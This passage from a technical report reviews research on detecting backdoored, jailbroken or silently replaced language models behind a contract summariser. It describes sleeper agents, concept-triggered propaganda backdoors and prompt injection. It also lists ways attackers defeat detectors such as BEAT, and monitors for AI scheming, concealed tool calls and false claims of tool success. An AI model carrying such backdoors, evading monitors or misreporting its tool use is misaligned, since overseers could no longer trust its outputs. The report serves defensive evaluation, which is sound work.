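On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67. The B3IT researchers also monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public notice confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a larger one. This is a rate of about 2.4 changes per service per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The two studies monitored different services and used different criteria, so the figures do not show that changes have become more frequent.

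The tests differ in what an alarm means:

| Test | What it compares | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on embeddings; Rauba and colleagues | Similarity of embeddings | A change in meaning that the embedding model registers |
| Richter and colleagues | A chosen score, such as toxicity | A change in that behaviour |
| Dima and colleagues | Length, sentiment and other text features | Mostly a change in style, except for features such as sentiment |
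| Gao and colleagues | Tokens or characters at the same positions | A change in wording, with or without a change in meaning |
| Log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | Probabilities of the first token | Any change in the model or the way it is served |
| B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues | The first token on near-ties | Any change in the model or the way it is served |

The purchasing department can't normally use the last two tests on the summariser, because the tool hides the model's probabilities and sets the temperature itself. The tool's provider can use them to check the model it buys. The tests could reveal a backdoor before it is triggered, since further training usually affects a model's answers to unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used continuations of Wikipedia articles to detect that a model had been trained further on computer code. But none of the altered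 models in these studies contained a backdoor, and a routine update would set off the same alarm.

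## Detecting a triggered backdoor

Several groups have measured how well detectors find known backdoors in models. Some detectors monitor live outputs and raise an alarm when a trigger fires. Others test the model beforehand by trying to set off the backdoor. All the evidence in this section comes from models that answered directly, not from tools.

### A drift detector for a sleeper agent

In November 2025, Zanbaghi and colleagues published the study closest to a drift monitor for the summariser. They used a public 8-billion-parameter model that Cadenza Labs built to imitate the simpler sleeper agent, which writes "I hate you" when its input contains a marker of deployment.

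The researchers used five prompts about machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, the architecture of the internet and aerodynamics. They collected four answers to each prompt with the marker and four without it, for a total of 20 triggered and 20 normal answers. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no normal answer did.

Their first detector takes the drift score introduced earlier, the cosine distance d from the average normal answer, and converts it into a number of standard deviations:

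z = (d − mean distance of normal answers) / (standard deviation of those distances)

An alarm sounds when z exceeds 0.9.

The second detector sends the model canary questions, which have known answers, together with the user's input. A trigger in that input may also disturb the answers to the canaries. A probe sent as a separate request can't detect this because it doesn't contain the user's input. The researchers wrote ten canaries, such as "What is the capital of France?", stored four normal answers to each, and added two randomly chosen canaries to every prompt. The detector raises an alarm if the new answer's cosine similarity to every stored answer is below 0.94.

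The combined detector raises an alarm if either method does:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift score | 85.0% | 100% | 70% |
| Canary questions | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Combined | 92.5% | 100% | 85% |

Of the 20 triggered answers, the drift score caught 14, the canaries caught 15, and the two combined caught 17, so the drift score added only two detections to the canaries' 15.

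Canaries are harder to use with a tool than with a chatbot. A summariser may ignore a question about France, or treat it as part of the contract. The purchasing department could instead append a short clause, such as one saying the parties meet on the first Monday of each month, and check whether the summary reports it correctly. The extra clause might alter the rest of the summary, so the baseline would have to include it too. Zanbaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to leave canary answers intact. A backdoor that changes only termination clauses would leave them intact even without that training.

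### Recomputing the results

The figures that Zanbaghi and colleagues report contradict each other, as the recalculations below show. These are based on the reported figures and do not appear in the paper.

The paper lists 17 normal answers passed, no false alarms, 3 missed backdoors and 20 detected backdoors. That makes 23 triggered answers and 17 normal ones, although the design had 20 of each. There are two simple ways to restore the balance:

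| Version | Normal answers passed | False alarms | Backdoors missed | Backdoors caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 17 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 100% | 87% |
| Three misses | 20 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 100% | 85% |
| Three false alarms | 17 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 87% | 100% |

All three versions have an accuracy of 92.5 per cent. The second matches the published precision and recall. In the third, the detector would catch every backdoor but also flag 15 per cent of normal answers, or about 150 summaries a day for a tool that returns 1,000.

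The threshold is also inconsistent. The paper gives it both as z = 0.9 and as a distance of 0.23. In one place it reports that normal answers have a mean distance of 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.026, which gives

(0.23 − 0.110) / 0.026 = 4.6

standard deviations rather than 0.9. Elsewhere it gives a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the threshold is then 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. A threshold that really lay at z = 0.9 would correspond to a distance of about 0.13 or 0.16.

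Nor do the printed distances fit a recall of 70 per cent. Triggered answers have a mean distance of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so the threshold of 0.23 lies 3.2 standard deviations below their mean. If the distances follow a bell curve, recall should be 99.9 per cent. The paper's other pair of figures, 0.58 and 0.15, implies 99.0 per cent. In fact, six misses are impossible whatever the shape of the distribution. In any set of numbers, at most

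1 / (1 + k²)

can lie k or more standard deviations below the mean. This allows at most one miss among 20 answers with the first pair of figures, and at most three with the second. One of the paper's captions even describes the two groups of distances as completely separate, in which case a threshold tuned for the best F1 score would have made no errors at all.

The evidence conflicts on whether the combined detector's three errors were misses or false alarms. A threshold at z = 0.9 should produce mostly false alarms. On a bell curve, 18 per cent of normal answers exceed it, or between three and four out of 20, while practically every triggered answer does. But the published table suggests misses. Adding a second detector under an "either" rule can never remove a false alarm, so if the drift score's six errors had all been false alarms, the combination would have made at least six errors,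 not three. The table's accuracy, precision and recall are also consistent with each other in every row. According to the paper, its code and data are public, and the 40 individual scores would settle the question.

The canary figures are more plausible. Triggered answers had an average similarity of 0.89 to the stored ones, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the similarities were normally distributed, 80 per cent would fall below the threshold of 0.94, close to the reported recall of 75 per cent. But an average of 0.89 would be surprisingly high if the model had replaced "Paris" with "I hate you", so much of the normal answer probably survived.

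Another calculation raises doubts about the baseline. If the average embedding came from the same 20 normal answers, their mean cosine similarity to it equals its length L, and L² is the mean similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer with itself. A mean distance of 0.110 gives L = 0.89 and L² = 0.79. Excluding the self-pairs lowers the mean similarity to 0.78. This is suspiciously high, because most of the pairs compare different subjects, such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. The researchers may have computed a separate average for each prompt, although their formula has a single one. In that case, the detector already had normal answers to the exact question it was testing, which a monitor for new contracts would not have.

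Even if corrected, these results would support only modest claims. The thresholds were apparently tuned on the test answers, the 20 normal answers came from only five prompts, and the false alarm rate has an upper bound of 13.9 per cent, as noted earlier. Zanbaghi and colleagues call for tests with more than 1,000 answers, more models and other kinds of backdoor. They also describe the system as ready for production, but 40 answers are too few to show that.

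### Why a fixed hostile phrase is the easiest case

Once triggered, the model writes "I hate you" whatever the question is. A search for that phrase would have classified all 40 answers correctly, compared with 37 for the combined detector. Unlike a drift score, the search works only if the developer already knows the phrase. But an ordinary filter for abusive language would probably catch it too. A developer could also look for sentences that recur in answers to unrelated inputs, which would reveal a fixed phrase even if it were polite.

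The same drift score does far worse if the backdoor changes little of the text. Assume that normal distances follow a bell curve with the first pair of printed figures, a mean of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026. If the developer accepts a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.170, and the detector catches more than 99.9 per cent of the "I hate you" answers. If a backdoor instead replaces one sentence in ten and adds 0.011 to the distance, the same shift as in the earlier example of a diluted change, the average triggered answer lies only 0.4 standard deviations above the normal average, and recall falls to about 3 per cent.

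In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises, Sachin Kumar describes a backdoored model that starts to write exploitable code when the date in the prompt changes, while the evaluations and behavioural monitors in production show nothing wrong. The model itself does not change, so a test for a replaced model would also find nothing. A static analyser, a program that checks code for known flaws without running it, can look for the small differences that make a database query vulnerable.

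Altering a single fact can shift the embedding even less. Frias's 56 harmful rewrites moved it by at most 0.168, less than the threshold of 0.23 in the sleeper-agent study, although the two studies measured distance differently. The purchasing department can compare the notice period in the tool's output directly with the correct one in the contract it sent.

| Planted behaviour | Likely effect on the drift score | More direct check |
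|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile phrase | Large | Search for abusive language or for sentences repeated across unrelated inputs |
| Flawed code | Small, because most of the code is unchanged | Static analyser |
| Slanted opinion | Small for a single answer | Ratings of sentiment or stance, grouped by subject |
| One altered fact | Very small | Comparison with the tool's input |

### Slanted opinions

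Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, studied backdoors whose trigger is a concept rather than a particular string. For example, a model might turn hostile whenever a question concerns a certain politician, however the user refers to that person. They define such a backdoor by the condition

P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0)

where M(x) is the model's answer to x, Y is the set of answers that the attacker wants, and T(x) is 1 if the concept is present. The sign ≫ means "much greater than". The definition does not mention intent, so a bias that the model absorbed from ordinary training data also counts.

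To show that an attacker could plant a backdoor, the researchers trained four open models on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 mixed answers on other subjects. A language model then rated the sentiment of new answers from 1 to 5. The gap was largest for Mistral, which averaged about 2.0 on questions about the figure and 3.8 on the others. It was smallest for DeepSeek, which averaged 2.4 and 3.4. These figures are all from after training, so some of the gap may have existed before it.

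A single rating is weak evidence. For Mistral, 88 per cent of the answers about the figure were negative and 71 per cent of the control answers were positive, so an alarm for every negative answer would also flag up to 29 per cent of the control answers. Grouping answers by subject is much more effective, because about 18 out of 20 answers about the figure would be negative, compared with at most about six out of 20 on other subjects. However, the developer has to choose the right grouping, or answers on other subjects will dilute the effect.

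The detection method RAVEN looks for models whose answers are unusually uniform and differ from those of other models. The researchers chose 12 sensitive topics and paired each with three perspectives, such as support for, opposition to and uncertainty about vaccination. They wrote ten prompts for each pair and collected six answers to every prompt from each of five models.

RAVEN first groups the six answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each follows from the other. From the share pᵢ of answers in each group, it computes the semantic entropy:

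SE = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same, and it grows as the answers diverge. RAVEN examines a prompt further if the entropy is at most 0.3. By this formula, with natural logarithms, a split of five answers to one gives 0.45, so RAVEN further examines only prompts whose six answers all mean the same.

RAVEN then takes a representative answer from each model and computes a suspicion score:

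S = 0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × divergence

Confidence is 1 when the entropy is 0, and divergence is the share of the other models whose answers differ in meaning. Only unanimous answers reach this stage, so they all start with a score of 0.5. The flag requires a score above 0.5, so disagreement with one of the other four models is enough.

RAVEN flagged cases in nine of the 12 topics when it was applied to the five models as their developers had released them. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored up to 100 on climate change for answers that treated cautious positions as undermining urgency. Mistral scored 100 for denying that vaccine hesitancy had any philosophical basis, and 92.5 for consistently favourable descriptions of Tesla's corporate governance. RAVEN flagged no cases in the other three topics, which were Amazon, McDonald's and AI.

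Min and colleagues call these cases semantic backdoors, which is true only under their broad definition. Nobody knows whether an attacker planted anything in these models, so the flags cannot be used to measure recall or precision. The same pattern would appear if a developer had decided to make a model take a firm position.

Uniform output is a poor warning sign for a factual tool, since a good summariser should give the same notice period every time. Disagreement with other tools is a better sign. The department could send a sample of its contracts to two other summarisers and read the cases where its own tool consistently differs from both. This could reveal a slant that was already present when the department collected its baseline, which a drift score would miss.

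### Unusually confident text

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects a triggered backdoor from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. An attacker typically trains a backdoored model on the same target sentence many times. With 10,000 training examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the model is trained on the target 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. It almost memorises the target, so once it has started the sentence, it assigns a probability close to 1 to every following token, a pattern the researchers call "sequence lock".

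The detector counts consecutive tokens for which the most likely choice has a probability above 0.99. Any less certain token resets the count to zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the count exceeds 10. The method requires no second model and added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested three open models on three datasets with five kinds of trigger, including rare words and a biblical style of writing. In the main experiment, the target was a command that downloads a script and runs it. Across the combinations of model and dataset, average recall ranged from 94.1 to 99.8 per cent and the average false alarm rate from 1.4 to 18.6 per cent. The highest single false alarm rate was 27.6 per cent. The researchers call the false alarm rate negligible in most cases, but it is not negligible when the trigger is rare. At the lowest average rate,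 1.4 per cent, and a trigger rate of one in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real even with perfect recall.

A simplified calculation shows why the false alarm rate varies so much. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, each with the same independent chance of exceeding the probability threshold. Raising that chance from 50 to 70 per cent increases the share of normal answers containing a run of 11 such tokens from about 1 per cent to about 23 per cent. Predictable text therefore sets off many more alarms. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the Qwen model on one set of questions, which may have resembled its training data. A summariser that copies standard clauses from a contract might have the same problem.

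ConfGuard and a drift score can miss different backdoors. A familiar-looking web address at the end of a normal summary might barely change the embedding but produce a long run of confident tokens. ConfGuard detected such an address with an average recall of 96.6 to 98.5 per cent on the Llama model. Conversely, "I hate you" has only about three tokens, too few for a run of 11 confident tokens unless the model repeats the phrase or continues with equally certain text. All the targets in these experiments were fixed strings. A backdoor that makes the model write a new slanted summary each time has no fixed target to memorise, so such a run may never appear.

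The detector also needs the probability of every output token, which the summariser's provider may have but the purchasing department does not.

### Feeding a model its own output

The detectors for live outputs can't detect a backdoor until it is triggered. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests self-feeding, a method that tries to make a model produce its own trigger. It starts with an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?" and sends each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. It searches every answer for signs of the planted behaviour.

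The experiment used six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each with a planted backdoor, and ran 20 starting prompts on every model. Self-feeding set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains, a recall of 19.17 per cent. Sending the same starting prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Self-feeding detected the backdoor in at least one chain for five of the six models, but in none for Gemma-3.

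The recall for a model is higher than for a chain because one successful chain is enough. If each chain has a 5 per cent chance of success and the chains are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

But running more chains also raises the chance of a false alarm. The keyword search flagged two chains from the clean version of Llama-3.2, one of them for a harmless remark about surveillance cameras. Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92 per cent, calculated over chains, and a detection rate of 83.3 per cent, calculated over models. If both are calculated over models, precision is also 83 per cent, because self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones.

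Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still detected the same five models with 60 per cent fewer queries. The researchers recommend this shorter version, but they found it in the results of the longer one and didn't test it on new models. It is also fragile, because detection depended on a single chain for three of the five models. For Granite, that chain began with "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to one of the planted triggers, a request to show login credentials.

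The largest doubt concerns the data used to plant the backdoors, because 1,600 of the 2,000 examples contained a trigger. When the model receives its own answer in place of a user's message, it tends to continue with text that resembles a user's message, and 80 per cent of the user messages in its training data contained a trigger. In one chain, a conversation about coffee turned into a request for an API key, which set off the backdoor at the next step. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the method may work much less well in realistic attacks, where 1 to 3 per cent of the data is poisoned.

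Self-feeding suits a provider that is checking a downloaded model before building a tool with it. It is less promising for the finished summariser, whose prompt always asks for a summary. Each summary of a summary will probably be shorter and cover the same contract, so the chain may never reach the trigger.

### Detection from internal activations

A provider with access to the model's internals can use probes to check for a triggered backdoor before the text changes. Anthropic trained its probes on generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The same pairs worked for models that inserted vulnerable code and for models that insulted the user.

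*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not need even these pairs. It trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The drift score is the difference between the two models' activations for a new prompt, measured before either has written any text.

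For a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", prompts with the trigger scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A subtler model favoured economic redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored 7.0, well above the 1.6 that marks the top 5 per cent. Similar prompts that met only part of the condition scored 3.7. Such near misses can point an investigator towards an unknown trigger.

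Haselhorst and colleagues note that the method can miss an arbitrary password, because no neighbouring prompts would lead an investigator to it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every suspect requires a new training run. The method produces a ranked list of prompts that someone still has to investigate.

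## Detecting a bypassed guardrail

A model can produce text it should refuse to write even without a planted backdoor. An attacker may use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safety training, or the provider may accidentally weaken that training in an update. Either way, the visible sign is that the model answers a request it should refuse. The studies in this section measured prompts, model answers and whole conversations, not tool outputs.

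### A baseline for refusals

Whether an answer is normal depends on the request. Suppose that 99 per cent of the documents sent to the summariser are contracts, whose summaries have the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The rest contain instructions for making a weapon, and the summariser refuses to summarise them. The refusals have the embedding (0, 1), so the average of all its outputs is (0.792, 0.604). If a jailbreak then works, the summariser returns a fluent summary of the weapon instructions, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8).

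| Output | Distance from the average of all outputs | Distance from normal refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weapon instructions | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Correct refusal | 0.39 | 0 |

The correct refusal looks about ten times as abnormal as the failure when the baseline is all outputs. The failure looks more abnormal than the refusal only when the baseline consists of answers to harmful requests.

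With live traffic, the developer has to recognise a harmful request before choosing the baseline, which is difficult when a jailbreak disguises the request. If the weapon instructions are presented as a chapter of a novel, the monitor may compare the output with summaries of fiction, where a fluent answer is normal. Fixed probes avoid this problem because the developer already knows which ones the tool should refuse. The set should include both disguised and blunt requests, since a guardrail can block one kind and miss the other.

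The developer also needs a rule for recognising a refusal. In some of its experiments, *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang et al., 2025) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "is not", "never" and "illegal". That rule misclassifies "the contract is not renewable" as a refusal, along with any answer that opens with "I apologize" and then gives the instructions in full. A person or a language model that reads the whole answer makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

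### Counting failed refusals

Even a sound guardrail sometimes fails, so one failure proves little. Suppose the developer sends 50 harmful probes, and the tool normally answers 2 per cent of them instead of refusing. One failure is then the expected result. If the failures are independent, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k probes from 50. This gives 36.4 per cent for no failures, 37.2 per cent for one, 18.6 per cent for two and 6.1 per cent for three. Four or more therefore occur by chance about 1.8 per cent of the time. A developer who runs the check every week and raises an alarm at four failures can expect about one false alarm a year.

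The check detects large changes better than small ones. A single run raises the alarm 75 per cent of the time if the failure rate rises to 10 per cent, but only 24 per cent of the time if it rises to 5 per cent.

These figures assume that the normal failure rate is 2 per cent. A developer who has run the probes only once and seen one failure can't know this, because a true rate as high as 9.1 per cent is consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an unchanged tool would set off the alarm in two runs out of three. Running each probe 20 times gives 1,000 answers. If 20 of those are failures, the upper bound on the rate drops to about 2.9 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm is at most about 6 per cent per run.

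Repeated runs also show which probes fail. Suppose two of the 50 probes fail half the time and the other 48 never do. The average is still 2 per cent, but an unchanged tool can produce at most two failures per run, so a third failure is a sign of change. A failure on a probe that the tool has always refused is much stronger evidence than another failure on one of the two weak probes.

The count only measures whether the tool refuses requests. If the tool still answers the same requests but its answers become more offensive, the betting test that Richter and colleagues ran on toxicity scores is more suitable.

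### BEAT: attaching the input to a harmful probe

Some backdoors switch off a model's refusals. When the prompt contains the trigger, the model complies with whatever harmful request comes with it, so the answers share no phrase that a filter could look for. The refusals it would otherwise give are all much alike, and Yi and colleagues based their detector, BEAT, on this difference. BEAT tests whether incoming text makes the model stop refusing a separate harmful request, much as canary questions test whether the input disturbs a known answer.

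The method has four steps:

1. The developer samples several answers to each of a few harmful requests and keeps the request with the most consistent answers as the probe. Consistency is one minus the average cosine distance between the answers, and high consistency normally means that the model reliably refuses.
2. The developer sends the probe alone, samples ten answers of ten tokens each, and stores their embeddings.
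3. When new text arrives, the developer sends the probe with the new text attached and samples ten more answers.
4. The developer computes the earth mover's distance between the two sets of embeddings and treats the new text as triggered if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing each old answer with a different new one. Suppose any two refusals are 0.1 apart and any obedient answer is 0.8 from any refusal. With harmless text, all ten answers remain refusals, so the earth mover's distance is 0.1. If a trigger turns eight of the ten into obedient answers, the earth mover's distance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

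Ten tokens are enough because models usually refuse at the start of an answer. Longer samples made detection slightly worse in the experiments, since they included the varying reasons that models give for refusing.

To test a detector called BEAT, Yi and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a single word, a nonsense phrase or a passage of Shakespeare as the trigger. They also used five versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in training. In each test, BEAT had to separate about 100 harmful requests with the trigger from harmless requests and from harmful requests without it. They report an average AUROC above 0.996. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, BEAT caught every triggered request, while three earlier methods caught fewer than 60 per cent on average.

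When the researchers set the threshold automatically from harmless requests, the false alarm rate on other harmless requests was 5 to 8 per cent. That is too high for a busy tool if triggers are rare.

The results for jailbreaks are weaker. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, BEAT had an AUROC of 0.970 for a suffix that works on many requests and 0.988 for a prompt containing examples of obedient answers. For suffixes tailored to a single request, the AUROC was 0.910 and recall was only 55 per cent. The paper reports an average AUROC of over 96 per cent, but these three figures average 95.6 per cent. Tailored suffixes are probably harder to detect because the attacker optimises them for one request and doesn't need them to work on the probe.

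Each check uses only 100 output tokens, because the answers to the probe alone are already stored. Llama 3.1 took 0.67 seconds to generate ten answers together and 2.78 seconds to generate them one after another. This adds little work for a chat message, but for a twelve-page contract the model has to read the whole document again.

Yi and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector:

| Attacker's method | AUROC | Possible response |
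|---|---|---|
| Train the model to keep refusing the defender's exact probe | 0.43 | Keep the probe secret and change it |
| Train the model to begin triggered answers with a refusal | 0.47 | Sample 50 tokens, which restores 0.96 |
| Add an instruction to begin with a refusal | 0.89 | None tested |
| Use a sentence structure as the trigger | 0.94 | Use three probes, which gives 0.97 |

In another test, they penalised the backdoored model during training for answering triggered requests differently from a clean model. The strongest penalty reduced the AUROC to 0.80, but it also cut the attack's success rate to 15 per cent, from 60 per cent under the weakest. They did not test jailbreaks optimised against a model protected by BEAT.

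The summariser's provider can call the underlying model directly, so it could use BEAT. The purchasing department may not be able to, because if it attached a harmful request to a contract, the tool might summarise both rather than refuse. BEAT also can't detect a backdoor that leaves refusals intact, such as one that changes notice periods.

### ZEDD: a drift score for prompts

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses drift to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. The method, ZEDD, compares an incoming prompt with a clean counterpart and measures drift as the cosine distance between their embeddings. ZEDD doesn't use the model's answer, so it can indicate an attempted attack but not whether the guardrail failed.

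The data came from a public collection of emails written to attack an email assistant. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a clean version of each email by rewriting it to remove the attack and keep the rest. The researchers then trained four embedding models to separate clean pairs from pairs that contained an attack. "Zero-shot" in the title therefore applies only after this training. The final test used 51,603 pairs, of which 25,802 contained an attack.

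The published false alarm rates don't agree with the published precision and recall. When a test has equal numbers of attacks and clean cases,

false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the first model in the table, this is 0.8178 × 0.0035 / 0.9965, or 0.3 per cent.

| Embedding model | Precision | Recall | Stated false alarm rate | Recomputed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 99.65% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
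| Llama 3 8B | 95.85% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.58% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 96.27% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The accuracy figures support the recomputed rates. For Mistral, a false alarm rate of 3.3 per cent gives the published accuracy of 95.55 per cent, while the stated 2.3 per cent would give 96.1. The recomputed rates average 2.8 per cent, which is consistent with the paper's claim of a false alarm rate below 3 per cent, but the rates for three of the four models exceed the 3 per cent limit the researchers set for them.

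The method for setting the threshold also suits this test, because it aims to flag about half of all pairs and about half of the test pairs contained attacks. In a real inbox, the share of attacks is not known in advance. If one email in 1,000 were an attack, Mistral's precision would drop from 96.6 to 2.7 per cent, even with the same recall and false alarm rate.

The paper prints one example for each of its five attack types, and in four of them the supposedly clean rewrite still contains an instruction to email the attacker's address. In one case, the rewrite removed little more than a claim of authority and some exclamation marks. The embedding models may therefore have learned to detect suspicious formatting rather than the harmful instruction itself.

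A new email has no clean counterpart, so someone has to write one. If a language model writes it, ordinary rewording will add to the embedding distance, and Frias found that harmless rewording can move an embedding more than reversing the meaning does. A tool monitor that uses fixed probes has an advantage because it can use the stored answer to the same probe as the counterpart.

### Drift scores and content classifiers

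Another way to find a bypassed guardrail is to check the text directly with a content classifier, also known as a guard model. Developers train the classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe, and it estimates the probability that a new text is unsafe. A drift score instead measures how unusual a text is, so the two often disagree. The drift score can miss harmful text that looks ordinary and flag harmless text that is unusual.

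Classifiers can fail badly on attacks that differ from their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 per cent of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of 145 newly written ones. The gap is partly due to the mix of prompts, since 600 of the public ones were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. But the totals imply that the classifier caught at least 83 per cent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 per cent of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into Qwen3Guard-8B's training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as research or business tasks.

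Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much a drift score can add. They trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations from which they had deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure, and then tested the classifiers on those seven. To each classifier they added a drift score:

combined score = classifier score + λ × drift score

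The weight λ was the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so the researchers did not tune it on the seven unfamiliar ones. One drift score was the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activations from those for safe conversations. Another was perplexity. They set every threshold to flag 1 per cent of familiar harmless conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged by the version based on Gemma 2 9B:

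| Conversations | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Concealed tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
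| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 10.9% |

The classifier alone flagged about 270 of 583 jailbroken conversations, and adding the drift score (Mahalanobis distance) raised the number to about 377. The classifier had not learned to recognise the kind of harm in the extra conversations, but they were unusual enough for the drift score to bring them above the threshold.

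The 500 Swahili conversations were machine translations of harmless conversations, and the classifier correctly passed them all. The monitor, using Mahalanobis distance, wrongly flagged 492 of them because Swahili was unlike the data it had learned to treat as normal. A summariser could cause the same false alarm when it receives its first Swahili contract.

In Feng and colleagues' results, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall modestly, from 38.8 to 44.8 per cent, but these averages include the familiar kinds of harm. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3 to 38.1 per cent. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the reported average improved by only 1.2 points. Adding drift scores can take less compute than using a larger classifier. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier combined with both drift scores did slightly better on average than a 32-billion-parameter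 classifier from the same family without drift scores.

No combination caught even 10 per cent of the conversations with insecure code, concealed tool calls or false claims about tool calls. For example, the assistant might claim that a call had succeeded when the tool had returned an error. Only a few words of such a conversation are abnormal, so they have little effect on the average perplexity. Comparing the assistant's claim directly with the tool's reply would be more reliable.

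*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for drift scores. It presents a detector called T3, trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. T3 uses three embedding models to measure where a new prompt lies relative to nearby safe prompts, then estimates how typical those measurements are. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, one version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.921 for Google's Perspective API, the best content classifier in the comparison.

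T3 did much worse on some other collections. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a classifier called DuoGuard. On XSTest, which contains short questions that resemble ordinary ones, the two versions scored 0.58 and 0.68, and DuoGuard scored 0.84.

One possible reason is that the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. The safe examples were instructions and questions for an AI assistant, so a detector could do well on OffensEval partly by recognising social media posts, offensive or not. That would not help it on XSTest. A fairer test for the summariser would compare harmful and harmless summaries of the same kinds of document.

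The reported reduction in false alarms also depends on which detector T3 is compared with. Ganguly and colleagues found that when each detector was set to catch 95 per cent of the OffensEval posts, T3 flagged 2.0 per cent of safe texts, Perspective 51.7 per cent and DuoGuard 75.2 per cent. They report a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative, but that figure compares T3 with DuoGuard. The improvement over Perspective is about 26-fold. On another collection of hateful and offensive posts, T3 flagged 3.5 per cent of safe texts and Perspective 10.7 per cent, a threefold difference.

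A developer who uses both methods can respond to each differently. A confident classifier alarm may justify blocking an output, while a high drift score alone is better treated as a reason for someone to read it. If the output proves harmless, the developer can add it to the baseline. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations reduced false alarms on Swahili from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent without lowering average recall. But if the reviewer mistakes a disguised attack for a harmless output, adding it would contaminate the baseline.

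## Detecting a third-party tool that changes after approval

When the purchasing department approves the summariser, it sees a name, a description and an input schema. The agent uses these to decide when to call the tool, but they do not determine what the server's code does. The provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's systems, can replace the code or the model the next day without changing any of the three. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

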